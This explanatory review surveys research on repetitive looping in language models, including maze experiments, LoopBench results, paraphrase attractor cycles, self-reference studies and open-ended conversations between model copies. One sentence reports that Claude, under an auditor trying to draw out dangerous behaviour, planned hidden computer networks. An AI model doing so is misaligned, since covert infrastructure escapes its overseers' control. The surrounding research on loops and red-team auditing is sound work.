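Real reasoning text is too messy to show exactly which steps a model has failed to learn, so Pipis and colleagues built a small artificial task, a kind of maze called a star graph. A start node leads to a root, which splits into five branches of four steps each, with the goal at the end of one branch. The model receives a list of the connections, the start and the goal, and has to write out a walk from start to goal. The only hard step is choosing the branch, because every node after the root has only one way forward.

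The training walks moved towards the goal with a probability of 0.7 at each node and jumped back to the start with a probability of 0.3. The researchers trained a model with 85 million parameters on two million of these walks. (In October 2026 they corrected a software error that had let filler tokens into the training, and retrained the affected models. Some results changed, but the main conclusions didn't, and the experiments on existing reasoning models were unaffected. The maze results here are the corrected ones.)

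Under greedy decoding, the model went back and forth between the start and the root repeatedly, but after a while it took a branch and followed it to the end. It chose the right branch about as often as chance. The simple theory predicts that the loop would never end, because it treats each visit to the root as identical, whereas a language model's input also contains the walk so far. When the branches were only two steps long, the same kind of model learned which branch to take at the root, reached the goal nearly every time, and looped little or not at all.

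Model size also had a large effect. In a version of the short maze with more possible node labels, a 12-layer network under greedy decoding returned from the root to the start an average of 0 times per walk, compared with about 10 times for a 2-layer network and about 53 for a 1-layer network. The networks had the same task and training, so this is good evidence that limited capacity can cause loops, at least in a maze. It fits the AIME results, where the smaller models in a family looped more.

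The smaller networks also overestimated the probability of jumping back to the start. Averaged over all visits to the root under greedy decoding, this probability was about 0.75 for the 1-layer network and about 0.47 for the 2-layer network, against 0.3 in the training walks. The 12-layer network did not overestimate it, averaging 0.29. On the long maze, however, networks of that size did overestimate it early in training, averaging 0.37 and 0.43 in two variants after the first 1%. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks learn a common, simple action early and then overuse it, much as Guan and Huang found for copied words, but they leave the question open.

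### Making the same mistake again

Loops can also arise when nothing is hard to learn. In another version of the maze, each training walk took one of the five branches at random. If the branch was wrong, the walk returned to the start and again took one of the five at random. At the start, the model only has to learn to give each branch a probability of 0.2.

No model learns this perfectly. A model might give one branch 0.21 and the others slightly less. The branch that was slightly ahead on one visit tended to be slightly ahead on the next, so with greedy decoding the model took the same wrong branch repeatedly. If the errors had changed from visit to visit, they would hardly have mattered, because the model would have tried different branches and soon found the goal.

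The researchers then changed the training walks to favour unvisited branches by a margin of 0.1. This small change eliminated greedy looping, and the model reached the goal every time without entering any branch twice. The original model's probabilities had not been far from correct, but when options are nearly tied, a very small persistent error decides which one the model picks.

Hard steps and persistent errors can combine to cause loops. In a maze with ten branches, the training walks took the correct branch with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Suppose a model can't identify the correct branch but can identify the wrong one it has just tried. It gives that branch a probability of 0.125 and spreads the remaining 0.875 over the other nine, or about 0.097 each. The branch it just tried is then its most likely choice. Pipis and colleagues propose this to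 explain why the trained model entered its most-visited branch 17 times on average under greedy decoding, when a perfect learner would go straight to the correct one.

OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved similarly on another AIME problem, which asks about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. An early mistake led it to conclude that the last digit had to be 0, although the available digits were 1 to 8. The model recognised the contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times. It eventually got out of this loop, but then got stuck listing sets of three digits that add up to 17. When the teacher model continued the response from the first contradiction, it corrected the mistake in all five greedy continuations. When it continued from inside the second loop, it looped all five times. So a model that would have avoided a loop can still fall into one if it has to continue a sufficiently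 confused text, which in ordinary use would be its own.

### A pinch of loops in the training data

In the looping AIME responses examined, the probability of the top token climbed towards 1 as the final loop continued, the same self-reinforcement seen in older models. The mazes alone did not reproduce this. The probability of jumping back to the start stayed roughly constant from visit to visit in one variant and drifted down in another. A hard step can therefore explain why a model starts going back, but not why it becomes so confident in doing so.

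Pipis and colleagues replaced 0.1% of the training walks with walks that only shuttled between the start and the root. After this change, the probability of going back rose towards 1 in most walks as visits increased. In the variant without exploration, at a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from about 6 to about 34, and the share of walks that reached the goal fell from 20% to 10%.

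For loops caused by persistent errors, adding 0.1% looping walks wasn't enough. With 1%, the average probability of the most-visited branch rose from 0.21 on the first visit to 0.80 on the tenth. At temperatures above zero, even 1% made only a small difference, because random choices usually broke the cycle before confidence could build up. The version that favoured unvisited branches had no greedy loop for the added examples to strengthen.

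So a model could learn self-reinforcement from a very small number of loops, perhaps because a training text that has already looped several times nearly always loops again, which makes another loop the best prediction. It is less clear whether this happens in real training. Web text contains some runaway repetition, but nobody has removed all of it from a large model's training data and checked whether the self-reinforcement disappears.

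### What temperature leaves unfixed

Raising the temperature reduces these loops because a model that samples at random will sometimes take a forward step even when going back is more probable. In the ten-branch maze, accuracy rose from 15% under greedy decoding to 80% at temperature 1. The model's probabilities are still mistaken, though, which makes its walks longer than necessary. In the five-branch maze with long branches and some exploration, walks at temperature 1 averaged 105.5 tokens, more than four times the 24.8 a perfect learner would need.

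Real models show a milder version of the same thing. At higher temperatures, the smaller reasoning models still wrote longer responses than larger models or their own teachers. A loop count would miss this, since a response that wanders for 20,000 tokens before reaching the answer doesn't count as a loop under the usual rule. Because responses stay long, Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap. They think a proper remedy has to change the training, for instance by making the examples easier for small models to learn from.

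### Circular reasoning

Duan and colleagues looked for problems that provoke loops, then recorded what happened inside the models. Their test, LoopBench, has 700 problems of seven kinds, all written by GPT-5. Three kinds are long calculations, such as square roots to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are long logic exercises, such as listing the moves for a tower of twenty disks or working out which of thirty people in a circle are lying. A standard instruction requires the model to show every step.

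They distinguish two kinds of verbatim loop. In a numerical loop, a digit or group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total. In a statement loop, sentences repeat. The rates below are for LoopBench. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with truncation sampling and a mild repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The closed models ran at their default settings.

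| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19% | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14% | 36% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 4% |
| QwQ-32B | 24% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 25% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4% | 0.3% |

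Statement loops are more common in reasoning models than in models without reasoning training, while numerical loops are about as common in both. Rates of numerical loops are also hard to interpret, because a correct answer can count as a loop. For example, one of the published sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a model that correctly writes out 700 zeros is counted as looping.

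Another sample is unfair in a different way, because it has no solution. The model must find a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9), avoiding every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3, except the two ends. Each move changes the sum by exactly 1, so any path has to pass through a point where the sum is 3, and all of those are blocked. Ideally, a model would point this out, but an endless search is less surprising when the task is impossible than when it is possible. These are only two of the 700 problems, and it is unclear how many of the others have similar faults.

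Duan and colleagues represented each sentence in a looping response by the model's average internal activity while writing it, then sorted the sentences into 200 groups. In the responses they show from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, the sentences began to cycle through the same few groups well before the wording repeated. During this earlier semantic loop, the model wrote things like "Maybe I need to approach this differently" but did not change its approach. Detecting the semantic loop makes it possible to predict some verbatim loops.

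Just before a statement loop, words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent and received more of the model's attention than in responses that didn't loop. Duan and colleagues conclude that this shift in attention drives the loop, but their comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses can't establish that. A model that isn't making progress would presumably write "Wait" often even if the word didn't cause the loop.

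They explain the persistence of loops by a V-shaped pattern of attention, in which the models attend mostly to the first and most recent tokens and little to those in between. This normally works well, but once a loop has filled the recent text with copies, most of the attention goes to the loop, which makes another copy more likely. The part of the response where the model was still making progress gets hardly any weight. The explanation is plausible and fits the measurements, but the researchers observed the attention without altering it, so they haven't shown that a different pattern would end the loop.

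They also found that a simple classifier could tell a model's internal state in a loop from its normal state with over 99% accuracy, and took this as a sign that a loop is a fundamentally different state. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a study of internal features in Qwen models, gives a reason to doubt that interpretation. It identified features that became active during endless repetition, and artificially strengthening or weakening them changed how much the model repeated itself. The attention account lacks this kind of causal evidence. Harmless repetition turned out to use the same features, although the researchers had expected it to depend on separate ones. The classifier may therefore mainly be detecting repetition, and a harder test would be to separate a loop from, say, a correct table with many identical rows.

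### How the two accounts fit together

The two accounts mostly cover different stages. Pipis and colleagues explain why a model goes back instead of forward, and Duan and colleagues describe how repeated ideas then turn into repeated sentences that dominate the recent text. A single response could easily go through both stages. The OpenThinker response about the letter G, for example, began with restatements in varied wording and ended in exact repetition.

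Tests of Google's Gemma 4 models provide some independent support for this sequence. When Lazaridis and colleagues gave the 26- and 31-billion-parameter versions difficult factual questions, the models often corrected themselves repeatedly, and either settled into verbatim repetition or kept starting again until they reached the limit. The 31-billion-parameter model once used thousands of tokens on the title of one television episode, and wrote "I am looping" along the way. Changing the neurons linked to repetition removed much of the verbatim looping, but endless self-correction mostly replaced it. This fits the idea that exact repetition is a late symptom and the missing fact is the underlying problem.

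The accounts conflict on whether model size affects looping. Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation, so they argue that the cause lies in how models generate text and not in limited capacity. But in their own figures, shown in the table above, the rate of statement loops falls with size in both the R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 families. Numerical loops rise with size in the Qwen3 family, from 19% to 26%, so combining the two kinds hides the trend in statement loops. Two families of three models don't prove much, but the trend agrees with what Pipis and colleagues found on AIME.

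Duan and colleagues have a better case on distillation. The distilled model R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has a lower rate of both kinds of loop than Qwen3-8B, so distillation evidently doesn't always make a student loop. The learning account could still be right, because it attributes loops to the gap between what a student needs to learn from the teacher's text and what it does learn, and that gap may be smaller for some students. But the account would be more convincing if researchers could measure the gap in a real model and predict the loop rate from it. So far, the strongest causal evidence for the account comes from the mazes.

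### Do frontier models have the same problem?

The highest loop rates come from models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, mostly under greedy decoding, which few people use for reasoning. Loop rates depend heavily on the decoding settings. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped in 37% of AIME responses under greedy decoding, but in under 7% when Duan and colleagues ran it on the 2025 problems at a temperature of 0.6 with a repetition penalty. Even small models don't loop much on easy tasks with sensible settings. Chen and Wang found loops in none of Qwen3-4B's prose responses and in 7% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

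The LoopBench results are the best available for large closed models, and they are encouraging. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 had hardly any statement loops on problems chosen to cause them, and neither had any loops on AIME. But both models date from 2025, and their developers don't disclose their size or training, so the cause could be scale, better training or some safeguard in the software.

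Later models can also loop. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* advises developers to leave the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower settings may cause looping, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. Pipis and colleagues would expect looping under these conditions. The advice reverses the older habit of lowering the temperature for precise work, but the guide gives no rates or cause. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports endless reasoning in about 3–5% of responses to logic and coding problems. In the user's example, the model checked a solution against one integer after another (67,108,863, then 67,108,864 and so on) until it ran out of tokens. One user's estimate is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the example is recognisably a loop.

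Some developers also treat repetition as a concern in larger models. The team behind K2 Horizon, a family of six open models, gave only the small ones a short extra stage of training to remove degenerate repetition. *Jais 3* (2026) describes Arabic versions of the same models, all of which received that kind of training, including the largest at 375 billion parameters. The large models may have looped too, or the developers may just have found it convenient to use one recipe throughout.

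There is a theoretical reason to think the problem could persist in models that learn mainly by reinforcement learning and have no larger teacher. In a simplified picture, such a model makes several attempts at a problem and then trains on the successful ones. Pipis and colleagues point out that the best of several attempts is, in effect, the work of a better model, so a gap between teacher and student remains, and there may still be hard steps the student can't learn. By the same reasoning, a very capable model would loop mainly on problems near the limit of its ability, so tests it finds easy would not reveal the looping.

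Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore any temperature a user sets, according to a blog post by the developer Vincent Schmalbach about the company's migration guide. This may protect users from a setting that causes loops, but it also prevents anyone outside Google from repeating the greedy test on these models.

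## Does an open-ended instruction to write about itself make a model loop?

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, prompted chatbots to "focus on any focus itself" and "continuously feed output back into input". If a model looped on such a prompt, there would be at least three possible causes: the prompt has no end condition, it brings in no outside information, and it makes the model its own subject.

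An instruction can be open-ended, be about the model, or bring in no new information without having the other two properties. For example, a request to reword a paragraph ten times brings in no new information, but it has an end and isn't about the model. None of the studies below varies all three properties in one experiment, but several vary one of them or show what happens when one is missing.

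### No task and no end

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google as agents that were told they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each agent worked in cycles, and its last message in one cycle became its input for the next. It could also save notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, for a total of 18 runs.

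In seven runs the agent gave itself a project. One agent based on OpenAI's o3 designed a variant of an algorithm inspired by ant colonies, wrote code for it and then found four bugs by reading through the code, because it couldn't run it. In four runs the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted what its first action in the next cycle would be, got it wrong and changed the experiment. In the other seven runs the agent theorised about its own nature. The choice depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, and Claude Opus 4.1 always theorised about itself.

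In 11 of the 18 runs, an open-ended instruction led a model to write about itself without being asked to. The software compared the agents' reflections across cycles and issued a warning when two were more than 70% similar in meaning. Such warnings were rare, and the temperatures were between 0 and 0.2, so there was little randomness to break up a loop either.

This is decent evidence that the lack of an end condition and a focus on the self don't quickly cause a semantic loop, even together. But ten cycles is a short run, and a comparison between cycles could miss a sentence repeated many times within one of them. The agents could also get new information from the operator. In one Opus run, the operator questioned a connection the agent had drawn to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and the agent dropped it and turned to scientific theories of consciousness. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the operator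 about eight messages per run. The o3 agents averaged fewer than one per run and still made progress, but they were writing about subjects other than themselves.

A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, did repeat itself. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) used it to build an agent that set its own tasks and could read and write files. When they encouraged the agent to explore, it often got stuck rereading the same files. Sometimes it finished a task without recording that it had, then set itself the same task in the next run.

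This repetition had little to do with self-reference. The tasks were programs such as calculators, password generators and palindrome checkers, and the agent didn't recognise its own source code when it read it. A better explanation is that each run started with an empty short-term memory. If the notes didn't mention the last task, the agent was in almost the same position as before and made almost the same choice. The tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together, but they report no counts, so it's hard to know how large the effect was.

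The two studies show that open-endedness doesn't always lead to repetition. Neither includes a matched group of agents with a stated end point, so they can't show whether open-endedness makes repetition more likely.

### No new information

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) gave three small commercial models tasks in arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. After each answer, the model received its own text back with an instruction to improve or correct it. The study ran 144 sequences of ten rounds each. In half of them, the model also got one piece of outside help in the third round, such as a calculation or a factual check.

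DeVilling measured how much each draft differed from the previous one using edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Dividing this number by the length of the longer text gives a score between 0 and 1. For example, changing "The tide is high" to "The tide is low" takes four edits, and the longer sentence has 16 characters, so the score is 0.25.

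Without outside help, the average score fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven:

| Model | Rounds 1–2 | Rounds 6–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.143 | 0.023 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.172 | 0.071 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.265 | 0.167 |

Smaller changes can mean that little is left to fix. But on the arithmetic and code problems, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly, so the models were often settling on wrong answers. In the sequences with outside help, the score rose 28%, from 0.148 in round two to 0.190 in round four.

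The main weakness is the instruction to improve answers *without adding new information*. A model that follows it will run out of things to change, so the prompt may account for much of the decline. The rebound is also less impressive than it looks, because a model will naturally edit its draft to include a new fact it has just received. A fairer comparison would give the other group a message of the same length with no new information.

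The decline also fell short of a full loop in many cases. DeVilling counted a sequence as settled when the average score over three rounds stayed below 0.05, and only 9 of the 24 unaided GPT-4o-mini sequences met that standard. This was a small study by an independent researcher, and it didn't include any of the larger models available at the time. It suggests that self-revision produces less and less new material, but it can't show how often this would happen under a neutral instruction.

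Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, offer stronger evidence because they asked for a change every time. They had models paraphrase each of 1,000 ordinary English sentences, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The text tended to alternate between two versions, even though most sentences can be reworded in a great many ways. In a sentence about the US Senate filibuster, GPT-4o-mini wrote "serves as a safeguard" in round seven, "acts as a protection" in round eight and "serves as a safeguard" again in round nine.

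If *Tᵢ* is the text after round *i*, *M* is the number of rounds and *d* is the edit distance divided by length, the strength of this two-step cycle is

τ = 1 − (1/(*M* − 2)) Σ *d*(*Tᵢ*, *Tᵢ₋₂*),

where the sum runs from *i* = 3 to *M*. A value of 1 means that every version is identical to the one two rounds earlier. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama-3-70B, which had a relatively weak cycle, scored 0.60. A high score alone could just mean that all the versions were alike, but each version was closer to the one two rounds back than to its immediate predecessor.

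Repeated paraphrasing can loop because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good rewording of A, then A is a good rewording of B. Once each is the model's most likely rewording of the other, the text alternates between them. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with other reversible tasks, including polishing a text and translating it back and forth between two languages.

This experiment also suggests that a model doesn't have to be working on its own output to fall into a cycle. The cycle persisted when the researchers rotated between four different models, so that models were rewording each other's text. It also persisted when they changed the wording of the prompt or raised the temperature. However, at each round the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which favours stock phrases. Ordinary sampling might produce weaker cycles.

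None of these prompts was about the model, and every paraphrase ended normally. The repetition appeared only across rounds, because a program kept feeding the text back. So, at least in a process like this one, a lack of new information is enough to produce a semantic loop without self-reference or any instruction to go on forever.

Authorship may still matter when the text contains mistakes. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) starts from earlier findings that models reliably fix an error attributed to someone else but fail to fix the same error in their own output. These findings are about correction rather than repetition, but they would help explain why the wrong answers in DeVilling's study survived so many rounds of revision.

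### The model as its own subject

Research on self-referential prompts rarely measures repetition. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports mixed results that depend on context, and most of the work it discusses is about introspection or paradoxes.

The experiment by Berg and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of subject matter. They compared the prompt about focusing on focus with one that asked for a history of the Roman Empire, "continuously building on the previous outputs". Both prompts are open-ended and neither adds new information, so the main difference is what the model writes about. They tested seven models, 50 times per prompt, and afterwards asked each model what it was directly experiencing, if anything.

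After the self-referential prompt, the models claimed some kind of experience in 66% to 100% of trials. After the Roman history prompt, six of the seven models never did, while Claude 4 Opus did in 82% of trials. The subject of the prompt clearly changes what a model writes. But Berg and colleagues didn't count loops, and a model can claim to have experiences without repeating itself.

Some of the study's material does hint at repetition. Part of one Gemini 2.5 Flash answer reads "The direct is the subjective. The subjective is the experience", and it continues in that style. The researchers also asked the models to describe their current state in five adjectives. Average similarity across models was 0.657 after the self-referential prompt and 0.628 after the history prompt. This small gap reflects how similar different models' word choices were, not how often any one model repeated itself.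 The self-referential prompt also ruled out abstract explanations, which left the models with less to write about than a thousand years of Roman history, so a shortage of material could have explained any additional looping.

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) used a prompt with a definite end. The model had to write 1,000 numbered observations of what happens inside it when it processes the question "What are you?", followed by one final word. This task combines self-reference with a lack of new information, which should make a loop likely. In one set of 50 runs with Llama 3.1 70B, 9 fell into repetition lasting more than 10,000 characters.

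Those nine runs came from a condition in which Dadfar altered the model's internal activity to make its writing more introspective. When the alteration was stronger, more runs became repetitive or incoherent. The experiments on repetition neurons showed that disturbing a network in almost any way can push it towards a loop, so the nine runs are weak evidence that self-reference causes loops. Dadfar also had a model write 1,500 numbered observations of a forest at dawn, which is a suitable control, but compared only the vocabulary of the two sets of writing and did not count the loops in either.

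In *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, Aviss (2025) also altered a model, Llama 3.1 8B, so that some of its internal state carried over from one token to the next. When the altered model told a joke, it doubled a few words ("Why did did the coffee bean"). When Aviss asked it to work out how its mind felt, it stuttered heavily, and at a higher setting it wrote "pause" hundreds of times. Difficult reasoning tasks had the same effect, so the repetition may not be specific to self-reference. The unaltered model, under greedy decoding, answered the same introspective prompt with a long essay that didn't loop. Aviss presents individual examples and says that statistical claims would need more research.

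There is no good evidence for or against the idea that an unaltered model loops more when writing about itself than when writing about something else. The researchers who had suitable comparisons were measuring other things.

### Sentences that refer to themselves

A sentence can also be self-referential without being about a language model, as in the classic example "This sentence is false." If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. Someone who tries to decide which it is step by step will keep switching between the two answers, which raises the question of whether a model does too.

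*When Self-Reference Fails to Close* (2026) compared paradoxes like this with harmless self-reference, such as "This sentence has five words", and with requests for a model to describe its own reasoning. It tested four open models on 300 prompts, using 106 measures of their internal activity. Activity was much calmer for harmless self-reference than for paradoxes, and on several measures it was as calm as for ordinary factual prompts. Paradoxes spread the models' attention more widely. Of 397 comparisons (one for each measure in each model), 281 separated paradoxes from harmless self-reference, but only 56 separated them from difficult reasoning without paradox. Much of the difference between paradoxes and harmless self-reference could therefore reflect how hard the prompts were.

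Paradoxes also led to contradictory output more often than ordinary prompts did, by 34 to 56 percentage points depending on the model. But the test for contradiction was crude. It flagged any response containing both affirmative and negative words, and a good explanation of why "This sentence is false" has no answer would probably contain both. The test also didn't measure repetition, so it could flag a short contradictory answer and miss a consistent sentence repeated up to the token limit. Responses in this study were limited to 128 tokens, which left little room for a long loop.

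The author has since replaced the study with a better one. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, uses puzzles that go round in a circle but do have an answer. Here is one:

- A says that B is true.
- B says that C is false.
- C says that A is false and B is true.

A depends on B, B depends on C, and C depends on A and B, so following the references never settles which statements are true. But trying all eight combinations of true and false shows that exactly one works, with A and B true and C false, so a model that calls the puzzle contradictory is wrong.

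Bae made a twin of each of 56 such puzzles, with the same answer but no circle, by replacing some of the references with "true" or "false". Four open models wrongly reported a contradiction more often on the circular puzzles than on the twins, by 31 percentage points on average. The gap was 57 points for Gemma-2-9B, 44 points for Llama-3.3-70B, and about 12 points for each of the other two.

Circular puzzles are harder, so Bae also rewrote each one as a list of logical conditions that didn't mention truth. The models answered only 18% of these correctly, compared with 32% of the circular puzzles, but they wrongly reported a contradiction much less often. In a smaller test, all the sentences referred to themselves, but only some could be settled step by step. The models reported contradictions 23 points more often for those that couldn't. Unresolved circularity seems to cause the mistake,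 rather than self-reference or difficulty as such. The earlier finding about attention didn't hold up in the closer comparison, where attention was slightly *less* spread out for circular puzzles than for their twins.

The new study allowed up to 4,096 tokens under greedy decoding, which is much better for spotting runaway output. At most about 4% of all responses reached that limit, so reasoning about circular puzzles rarely made these models run on indefinitely. A mistaken verdict of "contradiction" may even help a model stop, since it gives the model something to conclude. However, the prompts also asked for brief reasoning and a final verdict, which gave the models a very clear stopping point. The results might differ if the same puzzles came with an instruction to keep thinking.

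### An experiment that would separate the triggers

One way to vary the three properties independently is to give a model a page of facts about a language program and ask for numbered paragraphs of about 100 words each. The prompts would then differ in three ways:

- **Subject.** Half of the prompts say that the page describes the model itself, and half say that it describes another program. The facts are the same in both.
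- **End condition.** Half ask for 40 paragraphs, and half ask the model to keep writing paragraphs without stopping.
- **New information.** After every third paragraph, the software inserts a short message. In half of the runs it contains a new fact about the program, and in the other half it rewords a fact from the page.

This makes eight combinations. The shared page of facts controls for the amount of material available, since a model has much more information about rivers or Rome than about its own workings. The uninformative messages control for the interruption itself, which might disturb a loop whether or not the message contains something new.

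The outputs also have to be compared over the same length. A model told not to stop is following instructions when it continues, so reaching the limit shouldn't count as a failure here. Researchers could score only the first 3,000 tokens of each output, which a model would normally reach well before its fortieth paragraph, but they would need to report any outputs that ended earlier. They should count verbatim loops with a fixed rule, and judges who don't know which prompt was used should look for semantic loops. No prompt should ask for repetition or forbid new ideas. A temperature of 0.7 would be reasonable for the main test, with a separate run at zero.

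The possible explanations predict different results:

| If loops come from... | The experiment should show... |
|---|---|
| having no end condition | more loops when the model is told to keep writing, whatever the subject and the messages |
| a lack of new information | more loops when the messages only reword old facts, whatever the subject |
| the model being its own subject | more loops when the page is said to describe the model, even with new facts and a stated end |
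| the combination | few extra loops from any one property, but many from all three together |
| running out of material | loops that start later when the page of facts is longer, for both subjects |

More than one of these could be true. Suppose 5% of outputs loop when none of the three properties is present, 6% when only one is present, and 20% when all three are. Most of the increase would then come from combining the properties, and testing them one at a time would not reveal this.

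The experiment would need a fair number of outputs because loops are uncommon in many settings. Kwon and Zou, for instance, found degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs after topic-neutral prompts. Researchers would need about 430 outputs per combination to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% between two combinations at the usual significance level. Eight combinations would require 3,440 outputs, or roughly ten million tokens, per model, which is affordable. Researchers should spread these outputs over many wordings so that one odd phrase doesn't decide the result.

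A second experiment could test how working on its own output affects a model. Researchers would have the model revise a draft ten times, starting from the same draft in every run. They would tell it in half of the runs that it wrote the draft, and in the rest that a stranger did. If authorship matters, the drafts labelled as the model's own should stop changing sooner and keep more of their errors. The label should make no difference if only the lack of new information matters.

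On present evidence, the availability of new information seems most likely to affect whether a model loops. Repeated paraphrasing, which adds no new information, produces cycles, and models asked for more facts than they know tend to repeat themselves. Self-reference may matter mainly because models have so little to write about themselves. Any result would apply first to single outputs, because agents can get new information from their tools, and two copies of a model in conversation supply each other's input.

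Existing text could give a first indication much sooner. Anyone with the outputs from Berg and colleagues' two prompts, or from Dadfar's self-observation and forest runs, could apply a standard loop-counting rule to both sets and compare the rates.

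## What happens when copies of a model talk to each other without a task?

When two copies of a model talk to each other, a program passes each reply from one copy to the other as if a user had written it. Without a task, the conversation has no end condition and gets no new information from outside. The copies also often talk about themselves, so all three suspected triggers from the previous section can be present at once.

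### Claude's "spiritual bliss"

In May 2025, Anthropic described such conversations in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report published with the model. Its researchers connected two copies, gave them an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom", and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In 90–100% of interactions, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or similar spiritual themes, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or almost empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said that it hadn't intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

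Anthropic's 90–100% figure is the share of conversations that turned to consciousness, which came before the spiritual stage. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post about possible explanations, mistakenly gives about 100% for the spiritual stage. The system card gives no figure for that stage beyond "most". In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the experiments recalls a more uniform result, with "basically all" of the conversations going from consciousness to gratitude to something like bliss.

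The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript and averaged about 96 uses per transcript, while "eternal" averaged about 54. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji, but five in six had none. So a few of these conversations probably ended in verbatim loops, while most kept returning to a few themes and words.

Having a task didn't always prevent this. In automated tests where Claude had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. In one of them, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behavior, and Claude went from planning hidden computer networks to writing short lines in the style of Zen Buddhism. (Some of these tests set harmful tasks, so the 13% isn't an estimate for ordinary chats.)

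Anthropic also gave the copies a way to end the conversation. They used it after about seven turns, typically once they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but before any spiritual talk, emoji or silence. The bliss state therefore seems to depend partly on software that keeps requesting replies after the conversation has reached a natural end.

### Other models end up elsewhere

In February 2026, researchers tried a similar set-up on many other models. They gave each model the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and ran 30-turn conversations from five opening prompts, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." A model's conversations usually ended in roughly the same way regardless of the opening prompt, but the endings differed greatly between models.

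Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 designed protocols and decision rules and kept issuing new versions of them. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast produced increasingly wild strings of invented technical terms. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 discussed self-awareness, agreed that they were finished and exchanged empty messages, until one remarked that exchanging silence was also a loop. In other conversations, the models turned a big question into a governance framework and kept refining its procedures, or spent 30% to 50% of their turns saying goodbye.

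Giving the models a topic didn't always help. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing, the copies began with sensible questions about styles and training, moved on to why climbing gyms grade their routes differently, and ended up sending each other the same two short lines about it. The researchers then wrote a system prompt that banned GPT-5.2's usual habits, including designing systems and numbering versions. With this prompt and an open-ended opening, the conversation was natural at first, but by turn 22 the copies had built another decision procedure. With the same prompt and the climbing topic, they stayed on climbing in three runs, although they came to analyse falls much as an engineer would analyse a system failure.

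The five opening prompts all had the same relaxed tone, which may have invited spiritual or effusive talk. The climbing conversations suggest that GPT-5.2's habits don't depend on that tone, but they don't show whether other models' habits do.

Anthropic compared several generations of Claude in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns per model, using different phrasings of an instruction to act freely. These were some of the common endings:

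| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and then tried to stop talking. One promised to let the other's next symbol be the last word. The other thanked it and said that this would be the last word, but the exchange continued with a turtle emoji. The copies were in a semantic loop about ending the conversation, in a setting where neither could end it.

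Anthropic found no bliss endings in any model from the Claude 4.5 generation onwards. But *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 does reach the spiritual state, as do Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, all within the first half of a 60-message conversation. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly don't. Among the six models with five conversations each in the main analysis, 21 of the 30 conversations reached it.

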